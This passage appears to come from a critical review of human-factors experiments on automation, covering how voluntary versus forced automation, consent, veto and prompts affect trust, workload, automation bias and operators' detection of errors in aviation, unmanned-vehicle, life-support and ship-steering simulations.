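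These aviators were most willing to accept optional advice when they were busy, which is when people might be least able to consider it. Agreeing may have been easier than struggling on. If this pattern holds generally, forcing automation on people when workload is high would often give them what they would have accepted anyway. Forcing it would make more difference when workload is moderate and people would otherwise refuse. It would also make a difference for anyone too overloaded to notice the prompt, but the study cannot show how often that happens.

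The aviators' scores rose by 1.06 points for every additional 10 per cent of the time that they used automation. Ranes and colleagues conclude that automation improved performance. The combined score did improve, but this does not necessarily mean that the aviators did their own share of the work any better. The automation's target score was 70 in half the trials and 90 in the others, an average of about 80. Someone who scored 69 by hand would therefore gain about 11 points by switching to full automation, close to the 10.6 points implied by the observed slope. The aviators also chose how much automation to use, so those who used more may have differed in other ways.

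The estimated relationship between automation use and rated workload was close to zero (*p* = .957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept supervising the tasks they had handed over. Another possibility is that they turned automation on when they were already busy, which would hide any reduction in workload. This result and the flat workload ratings in the later experiment are reasons to be cautious about justifying forced automation as a way to reduce workload, at least when the automation is imperfect and the operator can see its mistakes.

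Ranes and colleagues also report that self-started automation contributed more to total use (0.309, standard error 0.041) than prompted automation did (0.193, standard error 0.052), and they attribute this to the operator's sense of agency. If the estimates were independent, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The type of task could explain the difference more simply, because aviators mostly started automation themselves for the fuel and tracking tasks, which run continuously, so it helps to leave automation on. Ranes and colleagues did not ask the aviators how much in control they felt.

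### Does choice govern trust?

Vogl and colleagues' boldest conclusion is that "voluntariness governs trust calibration". They base it mainly on a combined test of the trust measures, which favoured voluntary control (*p* = .002). Those measures were two questionnaire scores, the share of time with automation on, and how much the aviators looked at each of the four tasks while it was automated.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the automation works. To show that voluntary control improves calibration, researchers would have to vary the automation's reliability and find that trust followed it more closely when people had a choice. Vogl and colleagues kept reliability constant. Ranes and colleagues varied it, but their aviators, who were free to choose, used automation that scored 70 about as much as automation that scored 90. The later experiment can therefore show at most that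 voluntary control raised trust.

The combined test is doubtful. An *F* test has two degrees of freedom, which set how large *F* must be to count as significant. For seven measures tested together in 24 people, they should be 7 and 17, but Vogl and colleagues report 1 and 23, which would fit a test of a single measure. They also report an effect size, Pillai's trace, of 0.34. If that came from seven measures, *F* would be about 1.25 instead of the reported 12.10, and the result would be far from significant. The overall awareness result would still be significant after the same recalculation, with an *F* of about 3.4. Vogl and colleagues may have reduced the measures to a single score in a way they do not describe, but until they explain it, it is safer to rely on the separate measures.

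Those measures give little support to the conclusion. The aviators rated their trust in the automation's performance between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 7 in all four conditions, and their understanding of it between 5.0 and 5.2. Neither rating differed significantly between voluntary and forced control. The time with automation on did not differ significantly either, although Vogl and colleagues describe voluntary control as improving reliance and forced control as inflating it. The only trust measure that differed after correction was gaze at the automated fuel task, and that difference was barely significant (*p* = .049).

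Vogl and colleagues treat looking at an automated task as a sign of distrust. They also trained a statistical classifier to tell voluntary blocks from forced ones, and it was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier relied mostly on gaze, so its accuracy shows that aviators looked at different things in the two conditions, but it doesn't show whether trust was the reason.

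An aviator might watch the fuel task in a forced block for other reasons. The program could return the task at any moment, and the aviator would then have to know the state of the tanks and pumps, so even someone who fully trusted the automation would have reason to monitor them. In a voluntary block, the aviator would decide when to take the task back and could look just beforehand. The measure may also depend on how long the task was automated, because Vogl and colleagues describe it as the share of viewing time that occurred during automation. If the program automated the fuel task more often than the aviators would have, that share would rise without any change in trust.

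The gap between ratings and behaviour was wider in the study by Ranes and colleagues. Trust ratings did not predict whether the aviators switched automation on unprompted, whether they followed prompts, or how long automation stayed on. Vogl and colleagues give more weight to behaviour when the two differ, because people may say they trust a system and still watch it closely. That is reasonable when people are free to act on their trust. Under forced automation, use is not evidence of trust, so gaze is almost the only behaviour left to study, and it has the other explanations just described.

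An experimenter could test whether takeovers damaged trust by following each forced block with a free one. If they did, aviators who had just experienced takeovers should switch the automation on less often than aviators who had been free to choose. The experimenter could also ask aviators how much control they felt they had. Vogl and colleagues attribute the trust result to "perceived autonomy and control", but none of their questionnaires measured it, and the detailed display gave aviators some influence over the automation's decisions even in forced blocks.

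## Consent, veto and prompts when supervising several unmanned vehicles

The Army aviators did most of their tasks by hand and gave some of the work to the automation, but a supervisor of several unmanned vehicles starts with most of the work already automated. The vehicles steer themselves, a computer plans what each should do next, and the supervisor decides whether to accept its plans. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that an unmanned vehicle typically needed several operators and that the US Department of Defense hoped to have one operator control several vehicles.

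### One operator, one planner and several vehicles

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a simulation to study how people supervise several unmanned vehicles. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes it in detail. The vehicles search an area for hidden, moving targets, follow the ones they find and destroy those that are hostile. They divide the tasks by auction. Each vehicle bids according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. The computer also plans the routes and the refuelling.

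The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan. She can order a search of an area that the vehicles have neglected, and she must approve every weapon launch, but she cannot assign a task to a particular vehicle. When the planner has a better schedule, a button turns green and an alert sounds. Pressing the button opens a screen that compares the current schedule with the proposed one. She can accept the proposal, reject it, or add tasks that the planner left out and ask for another schedule. If she does nothing, the vehicles continue with the last plan she approved, swapping tasks among themselves when that helps. This is management by consent, but she is also free not to look at the proposal.

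In the experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues, operators who guided the planner improved the system's performance by up to 50 per cent, though they made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. The improvement is a good reason to keep an operator involved, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the right to reject schedules, because the operators also told the vehicles where to search.

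### Who answers the prompts

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested how often the planner should prompt the operator to consider a new plan. Prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and participants could also open the comparison screen whenever they liked. More frequent prompts raised workload, measured as the share of time that an operator was busy, and lowered performance. Because the researchers set the intervals, this is fairly strong evidence that too many prompts do harm.

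The researchers also compared operators who followed the prompts with those who did not. At least a third of the participants ignored the prompting intervals. The others, called "Consenters", performed better and had a lower workload. Participants chose for themselves whether to comply, and the two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that employers should require operators to answer every prompt. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner, and poor performers were more likely to dislike unmanned aircraft in general.

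Differences of this kind could produce the whole gap. Suppose that half of 100 operators are gamers, who score 80 on average, and the other half average 60, whether or not they comply with prompts. If 40 of the 50 gamers comply but only 10 of the 50 others do, the compliant operators average 76 and the rest average 64. The compliant group is 12 points ahead even though compliance has no effect, so requiring everyone to comply would not change any scores.

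In the workload comparison, time spent comparing schedules counted as busy time. Some operators who ignored the prompts opened the comparison screen more often than the planner prompted them to, so they were busier partly by definition. Workload may also affect compliance, as it seemed to among the Army aviators, who were more likely to follow prompts when they were busy.

An order to comply could also mean either that operators must look at each new plan or that they must accept it. Looking at plans at 30-second intervals could take a lot of time. Having to accept them would also remove the operator's judgement of the plan. About 35 per cent of the participants said the planner frustrated them, and an order to look at more of its plans would probably not have made them like it better. Researchers would have to assign operators to each kind of order at random to find out how it affects performance.

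### Letting operators set the interval

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, let operators control how often they were prompted. The 29 participants, aged 18 to 31, each completed three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could use an on-screen dial to choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

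| | Started at 30 seconds | Started at 45 seconds | Started at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed the interval, of 29 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Mean of the operators' average intervals | 65 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Median of the operators' average intervals | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Mean workload rating, 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 2.69 | 2.76 |

Operators turned the prompts off at some point in only 10 of the 87 missions. The starting interval strongly influenced the interval they chose. When it was 30 or 45 seconds, the median operator kept it. An employer who lets operators choose their settings may therefore still determine much of the outcome by choosing the default.

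Workload did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals, either in the ratings or in the share of time that operators were busy, although it had in the earlier experiment with fixed intervals. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial allowed operators to moderate their own workload. That is possible, but so many operators left the dial alone that it may not be the main reason. Operators may instead have ignored prompts that came too often. The experiment also had no group without the dial, and all the participants had used the simulation before, some of them in an earlier study. The statistical test treated the 87 missions as though 87 different people had flown them, which makes it harder to detect differences within the same person.

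Letting operators change the interval did not improve performance overall. They still found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time when they began with prompts every 30 seconds than when they began with longer intervals. This is surprising because they opened the comparison screen about as often in both cases. The alerts may have interrupted operators and hurt their performance even when they did not respond.

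The best interval is also hard to determine. Operators destroyed more hostile targets when they started with a 45-second interval than with any other. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier report on the adjustable prompts, found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. A rule about how often to consider new plans would have to favour one of these goals.

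### Consent against exception

The prompt experiments used management by consent throughout, whereas Ruff and colleagues (2002) compared it with manual control and management by exception for people supervising simulated unmanned aircraft. Summarising the results in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) report that performance was best under consent. They suggest that manual control did not reduce workload, while management by exception left operators too far removed from the decisions to notice problems in time.

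Ruff and colleagues also found that operators could neglect the automation when they were busy with something else. Trust depended partly on the level of automation and the number of aircraft, so the arrangements cannot be simply ranked by trust from this experiment. In the imperfect version, the computer's advice was right 95 per cent of the time. By the accuracy rule set out at the start, an operator who corrects half of this computer's errors does better than one who always follows it only if she wrongly rejects fewer than about one in 38 of its good recommendations.

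Ruff and colleagues' experiment is poor support for Vogl and colleagues' prediction about forced changes of control, because it compared levels of automation and did not test abrupt transfers between them. An operator may find management by exception tiring, or lose track of events under it, even if no task is suddenly taken away from her.

### Advice, consent and correction afterwards

Rebensky and colleagues added optional advice to the comparison in their own experiment. Their 41 participants, more than half of whom had never flown a drone, supervised four simulated aircraft in five-minute missions. The aircraft photographed soldiers, and the participant had to make sure each soldier appeared on the map as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each mission, the participant chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. Everyone worked under all four arrangements, in varying order.

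| Condition | What the computer did with a photograph | Targets identified correctly | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Distress score | Wrong routes, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Passed it to the participant | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested a label, which the participant could select or reject | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Consent | Selected a label, which the participant confirmed or changed | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 |
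| Veto | Selected and confirmed a label, which the participant could change later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

The "veto" condition differs from management by exception as this field usually defines it, because the computer filed each target as solved without waiting for an objection. The participant could correct the label afterwards. This is closer to forced automation with a right of correction, which suits labelling a map better than launching a missile, because a launch cannot be corrected.

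Identification was significantly better under consent and veto than under manual control or advice, and workload and distress were significantly lower. Advice was no better than manual control on any of the three measures, even though it gave participants the same information as consent. Under consent, the computer had already selected the label in the menu, and the message said that it had marked the soldier as an enemy, rather than that it thought the soldier was one. Participants could reject the label in both conditions. The improvement therefore seems to have come from saving participants a step or from the stronger wording, neither of which obliged them to comply.

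The improvement was also small in absolute terms. The aircraft missed two of 26 targets per mission and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. If missed targets counted against the score, as the description of the measure suggests, the computer's labels alone would have scored 22 out of 26, or 84.6 per cent. Participants who received advice checked these labels but scored about the same. Under consent and veto, they added roughly one correct target per mission.

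Veto had a drawback that the overall score does not show. Participants left more of the computer's wrong labels uncorrected as its role grew, and the most under veto. Under veto, they also found fewer of the targets that the aircraft had missed than they did in the other conditions. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency, and they recommend consent because it gave the best results across the measures. Their results do not fully support this, since participants corrected more wrong labels with advice than with consent, and chose no wrong routes with advice. However, the route errors were too few to support a conclusion, and even the difference between four errors and none could easily be chance.

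Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions (*p* = .262). Rebensky and colleagues also treated photographs that participants took themselves as a sign of distrust, and participants took the most with advice. But the aircraft did miss targets, as participants knew they would, so taking extra photographs was part of doing the job well. Participants with less to do would also have had more time to take them. The combined test of ratings and photographs fell just short of significance (*p* = .06).

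The analysis also left out six people whose trust ratings or numbers of photographs were far from the average. This makes the averages steadier, but it may have removed some of the people who trusted the computer least, whose behaviour a mandate would change most.

The experiment did not measure perceived control, but participants' comments give some hint of its role. One wrote of the veto condition, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me." Participants rated consent the most effective arrangement, at 4.1 out of 5, followed by veto and manual control at 3.7 each and advice at 3.3. They did not simply prefer whichever arrangement left them the most to decide. They rated advice significantly below manual control, and several complained that it still left them to categorise every target.

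### Setting the planner's goals

An operator who keeps rejecting a planner's schedules may have different priorities from the planner. Clare reports that one participant in the 2010 prompt experiment complained that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do", and that a few asked to change how it worked. Rejecting a schedule does not change the planner's priorities, so its next proposal may well have the same fault.

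Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let operators change the planner's objective function, the formula it uses to score possible schedules. Operators could prioritize covering the area, carrying out searches they had ordered, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. Selected goals had a weight of 1 and unselected goals a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission.

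Suppose one schedule scores 0.9 for area covered and 0.3 for tracking, while another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose also that the planner adds the scores, with a weight of 1 for the objective the operator selects and 0.05 for the other. If she selects area, the planner recommends the first schedule, which totals 0.915 against 0.44. If she selects tracking, it recommends the second, which totals 0.82 against 0.345. She can therefore reverse the recommendation by changing her selection, without having to reject anything.

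Thirty participants, mostly students, each used one of three versions, in which the planner's goals were fixed, the operator could select one goal at a time, or the operator could select any combination. Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In one of them, the orders changed every five minutes, for example from searching for targets to tracking them closely.

The version participants used made no significant difference to the area covered, the targets found and tracked, or the number of hostile targets destroyed. But participants who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could select only one (*p* = .013), and somewhat more accurately than those with fixed goals (*p* = .057). Both groups with adjustable goals updated target labels better than the fixed group when new intelligence arrived. Participants who could combine goals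 also had more spare mental capacity, judging by their reaction times to messages, and gave the highest ratings to their own performance and confidence.

Letting people select only one goal was riskier. Clare reports that they did better on individual aims, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke the rules of engagement, for instance by destroying a target without permission. Adjustable goals can therefore give operators more influence over the plan while causing it to omit something that they or their commanders still care about.

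The experiment averaged only ten people per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect on performance. An earlier study by Forest and colleagues, described by Clare and colleagues, suggests that people may value this kind of control even when it doesn't help them meet their instructions. Its six participants planned aircraft missions in advance and gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control over the planner's goals. However, their plans best met the two aims they had been told to pursue when they could not change the goals. They had apparently also considered factors that the instructions did not stress, such as risk.

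In all three versions of the thirty-person experiment, participants could accept, reject or modify each schedule, so the experiment did not show whether control over goals could replace the right to refuse a plan. Researchers could test this by letting two groups set the planner's goals and requiring one group to accept every resulting schedule.

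## Recommending an action or carrying it out: workload and missed failures

A computer can recommend an action or carry it out. Tatasciore and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, using a simulated submarine task. Participants classified contacts, which are other vessels detected by the submarine's sensors, while doing other tasks. One group had no automation. The computer recommended each classification to a second group and made the classifications for a third.

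Both forms of automation lowered workload. Participants who received recommendations did worse on their other tasks than participants with no automation. Those with automatic classification did not, but they were less likely to notice when the automation failed.

As in the air traffic experiments, weighing a recommendation takes effort, and the operator still has to enter the classification. That may be why the other tasks suffered, although a designer who looked only at workload would have missed the problem. Entering the classification also makes her look at the contact, if only briefly, and gives her a chance to spot a mistake. She doesn't need to look at a contact the computer has already classified.

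Leaving a decision to the operator does not always harm performance on other tasks. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than under full automation. How much a recommendation harms performance on other tasks probably depends on how much work it leaves to the operator.

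### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring or checking automation too little because one assumes that it works. Automation bias means letting a computer's advice replace one's own examination of the evidence. It can lead to a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, point out that complacency and automation bias overlap. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without checking it shows both. But an operator can also check the evidence, see that it contradicts the computer and believe the computer anyway, which is automation bias without complacency.

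Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane, using advice they could refuse. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Their performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response.

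### Three aids for a life-support system

Manzey and colleagues tested three aids with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally ran automatically, but valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. When an alarm sounded, the participant had to find the cause and send the right repair order. The repair took a minute, and until it was done the participant or the aid had to keep the oxygen or nitrogen under control. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

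One group of 14 participants worked by hand throughout. The other groups worked by hand in the first and last of the five 40-minute blocks and had an aid in the middle three. All three aids gave the same diagnosis. The first left the rest to the participant, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. Participants could reject the diagnosis from any of the aids, so even the third was a form of management by consent.

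| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, recommendations and automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Participants with any of the aids identified almost all the faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for those working by hand over the same blocks. Workload ratings fell in all four groups during the session, which suggests that practice helped, but they fell most with the third aid. Participants with that aid also got better at recording carbon dioxide as soon as the aid was available, while the other two aided groups improved more gradually and the manual group barely improved. Recommendations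 therefore did not harm the other tasks here, although they had in the submarine experiment.

The third aid's advantage in identifying faults is odd, because all three aids displayed the same diagnosis when the alarm sounded. Participants with the third aid accepted the diagnosis sooner. They spent significantly less time checking it than the group that received only a diagnosis. For the most complex faults, they often skipped the extra tests, such as adjusting the system and watching what happened, that would have distinguished two similar faults. Their speed therefore came partly from less careful checking.

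In the last block, everyone worked by hand again, without the aids. The groups that had controlled the system themselves during repairs kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, while the group with the third aid did slightly worse than before. This difference was significant but small, and all three groups could still diagnose faults as well as before. The group with the third aid seems to have kept its skill at diagnosis, which it continued to practise, but failed to develop skill at controlling the system, which the computer took over during repairs.

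### Looking without noticing

After 18 correct diagnoses in the aided blocks, the aid gave a wrong one. Manzey and colleagues had warned participants that it was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 participants with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. The number of people who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly among the three aids, but with only 14 people per group, even a fairly large difference could have failed to reach significance.

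Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, as if they had noticed something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these participants had looked at the readings without taking them in.

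The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 88 students and the third aid. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the participant had seen. Of the eleven people who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything, and four had checked everything but could not report it correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the reading they had opened showed it was well below normal. Only one person knew what the readings showed and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. These numbers are small, but they fit the results of the first experiment.

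Half of the 88 participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. The early failure also lowered trust, which recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but participants who had seen the failure continued to check more than the others. Among participants who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the rest. Showing operators a failure in training may therefore help them refuse wrong advice, and their trust ratings may be a poor guide to how carefully they check.

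### How much the right to refuse protects

In the first experiment, a rule requiring participants to accept every diagnosis would have made all 42 aided participants follow the wrong one. Because they could refuse, 24 of them rejected it. Someone who always followed the aid would get 18 of the 19 faults in the aided blocks right, or about 95 per cent. If participants accepted nearly all the correct diagnoses, and the 24 who rejected the wrong one then found the right repair, accuracy with free choice would be about 98 per cent. Free choice comfortably passes the break-even rule because participants hardly ever rejected good advice.

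The right to refuse the aid's advice still gave operators only limited protection. When the aid was wrong, 57 per cent of the people who had it avoided the error, compared with 93 per cent of people who had no aid. Requiring operators to open every relevant reading before accepting a diagnosis would not have closed that gap, because 11 of the 18 people who made the error had already opened them all. The rule could have helped the other seven at most.

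Participants also had unusually good conditions for catching mistakes, because they had trained for hours, had just received a warning, and had clear evidence against the wrong diagnosis. Operators who have used an accurate system for years might check less carefully, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce effects that build up over months or years. But these operators will probably also have seen the system fail, and seeing failures made participants more careful in the second experiment.

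How the system asks for agreement may also affect checking. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used essentially the same life-support task to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. Participants with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better when the aid later broke down, possibly because the veto period had a fixed length and they gained nothing by hurrying. An operator who must consent can finish sooner by confirming at once. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the arrangements and that practice had strong effects, so Lorenz's result does not show that a veto is safer than consent.

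### Pooling 18 experiments

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, including the first one by Manzey and colleagues, to examine the effects of increasing the degree of automation. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, and then by their results, treating conditions that did not differ significantly as ties. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and around zero if there is no consistent pattern.

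| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation stopped | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine work but made it harder for operators to take over when the automation failed. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Workload was lower with higher degrees of automation in six experiments, higher in two and no different in four. Situation awareness tended to decline as automation increased, but the analysts counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, so this result partly reflects automation bias.

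These averages measure how consistently an effect went in one direction, but not how large it was. A difference of two seconds counts as much as a difference of two minutes if both are statistically significant. Also, most participants were students.

The analysts concluded that losses grow when automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after the automation stopped. If this is right, most of the danger begins when a computer recommends an action, before it carries anything out. The analysts advise keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

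The evidence for that boundary is weaker than it appears from the figure of −0.90. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after the automation stopped, including one by Manzey and colleagues. In that experiment, people who had received recommended actions returned to manual work about as well as those who had received only a diagnosis. Manual performance was worse among people whose computer had also carried out the actions, one step past the supposed boundary. The experiment therefore supports a warning about automatic action but not about recommendations.

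More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data of this kind can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can work out from simpler ones. This is a good reason not to apply the averages directly to a power plant or a cockpit, but a weaker reason to dismiss the specific errors that Manzey and colleagues recorded, since it is hard to see why people would read gauges more attentively in a more complicated workplace.

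### Aircraft conflicts that the automation missed

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft on course to come too close and send one of them to a new altitude. For half the students, the computer did this itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide which pairs needed action and which would pass safely. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

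Participants whose computer normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts that they eventually resolved. Automatic action therefore slowed people's response to failures, but there was no clear evidence that it made them overlook more. A 12-second delay may be serious if the aircraft are less than a few minutes apart.

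The benefits of automatic action were also less clear than the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload was only slightly lower with automatic action, and the difference was not significant (*p* = .08). Participants with highlighting were more likely to intervene when aircraft would have passed safely (*d* = 0.63), but the computer had drawn their attention to many such pairs.

Trust was much higher in the group with automatic action (*d* = 0.95), although the automation missed the same conflicts in both groups. Across both groups, participants were more likely to resolve a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, so the data do not support blaming the extra trust for the slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that greater trust may reflect a better sense of what the automation will do. In their earlier experiment with the same automatic system,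 however, people responded more slowly when their trust rose, so the relationship remains uncertain.

For each point that a participant's workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. Participants were thus more likely to miss failures when they felt busier than usual, although researchers often attribute such misses to boredom. A right to intervene may therefore be least useful when an operator is overloaded.

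### Why forced automation is the closer match

The computer acted without the operator's approval in Tatasciore and colleagues' automatic condition and in Griffiths and colleagues' higher degree of automation. Both were forced automation, and neither experiment required anyone to carry out a recommendation. Griffiths and colleagues' lower degree of automation did not recommend an action, so their results cannot separate the effect of automatic action from the effect of receiving advice.

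An operator who must follow advice would still do the work herself, like the participants whose aid listed the actions to take. They kept improving at manual control, and she might too. But they had a reason to check each diagnosis because they could reject it. If she has to follow the computer whatever the readings show, she has much less reason to look at them.

Researchers could test this by comparing optional and mandatory advice directly and giving every participant a button to press whenever they thought a diagnosis was wrong. In the mandatory group, the button would only record the participant's opinion. If that group flagged fewer of the wrong diagnoses, the obligation itself would have made people less likely to notice errors.

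## A ship collision aid that operators may ignore

People who used the diagnostic aid in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiments hardly ever rejected good advice, so being free to reject it did little harm. In a ship-steering simulation by researchers at Colorado State University, people rejected more than a quarter of the good advice. No group in these experiments was required to follow the advice, so the effect of a mandate has to be calculated.

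### Steering past another ship

Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues first reported the main experiment in *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance* (2021). Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg reported it again at greater length, along with a second experiment, in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025).

In the first experiment, 72 psychology students each steered a ship online while another approached from the right. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose, with turns of 15 or 30 degrees available on either side. They could not change speed, although Wickens, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Nautical Collision Avoidance*, had found that people steering without an aid preferred changing speed to turning.

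The study measured safety by miss distance, the gap in pixels between the two ships at their closest point. After each trial, students saw a score that combined miss distance, efficiency (how closely the ship kept to its original course) and obedience to the rules of the road. Under the rules they had learned, a ship with another on its right gives way and passes behind it, which here meant turning right.

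Caskade gave each turn a penalty between 0 and 1 for each of the same three factors and recommended the turn with the lower total. Suppose a left turn gets penalties of 0.2 for safety, 0.1 for efficiency and 1 for breaking the rule, a total of 1.3, while a right turn gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0, a total of 1.5. Caskade would recommend turning left, against the rule, because the right turn would bring the ships closer together and take the student further off course.

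Thirty-two of the 40 trials required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of these, so its turn advice was right 87.5 per cent of the time. In the other eight trials, it correctly recommended staying on course. The students knew that the aid was reliable but imperfect, though not how often it was wrong.

### What the students refused

| Advice | Followed | Miss distance when followed | Miss distance when refused |
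|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right (correct) | 82% | 63.2 | 24.3 |
| Turn left (correct) | 61% | 50.9 | 42.7 |
| Stay on course (always correct) | 74.6% | 32.9 | 68.9 |
| Turn the wrong way | 68% | not reported | not reported |

The figures of 74.6 per cent for ordinary advice and 68 per cent for erroneous advice both come from this experiment, but the first covers only advice to stay on course. It is fairer to compare the 68 per cent with the 72 per cent of correct turn advice that students followed. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the students could tell good turn advice from bad. Pharmer and colleagues also report 76 per cent compliance across all 40 trials, which must be a mistake, because the rates for correct turns, wrong turns and staying on course are all lower.

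When students refused correct turn advice, the average miss distance fell from 60.7 pixels to 32.1. Refusing may not explain the whole gap, because careless students, or students facing an awkward approach, might have passed closer anyway. Students who complied more also had higher total scores (a correlation of 0.62), but students earned points for the same three things that Caskade used to choose its advice, so following the advice would tend to raise their scores.

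Refusing advice to stay on course had the opposite effect, increasing the miss distance. The ships would have passed safely anyway, so students who turned made an unnecessary detour. A larger miss distance is therefore not always a sign of a better decision.

### Building the rule into the aid

The students were much less willing to follow advice to turn left, which broke the rule they had just learned. Pharmer and colleagues argue that the students would have been even more reluctant if Caskade had ignored the rule. By their account, the aid in an earlier study, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), considered only safety and efficiency, and people followed 48 per cent of its correct advice to turn left. The students followed 61 per cent of Caskade's. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase to telling the students before the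 task that Caskade took the rule into account, so that they could assume it had a reason for departing from the rule.

This is weak evidence that explaining an aid increases compliance, because the two studies used different people and differed in both the aid and the instructions. An aid that penalises left turns recommends them only when their other advantages are large, so the students may have complied more because the advice was more obviously right.

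The earlier figure is uncertain. In their introduction, Pharmer and colleagues put compliance with left-turn advice in the 2020 study at 63 per cent, which would mean that compliance did not rise. Wickens and colleagues ran two experiments, which may explain the two figures, but the aid in their second experiment already took the rule into account. The effect on safety is also unclear, because Pharmer and colleagues conclude in one place that the new version improved safety and in another that it did not.

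### Showing how confident the aid is

The second experiment tested a different kind of explanation and, unlike the first, had a proper comparison group. Half of the 56 students saw a percentage confidence rating beside each of Caskade's recommendations, and the others saw only the recommendations. Caskade now gave the wrong direction in eight of the 32 turn trials. It made more errors when the two possible turns would produce similar miss distances, which made the choice harder.

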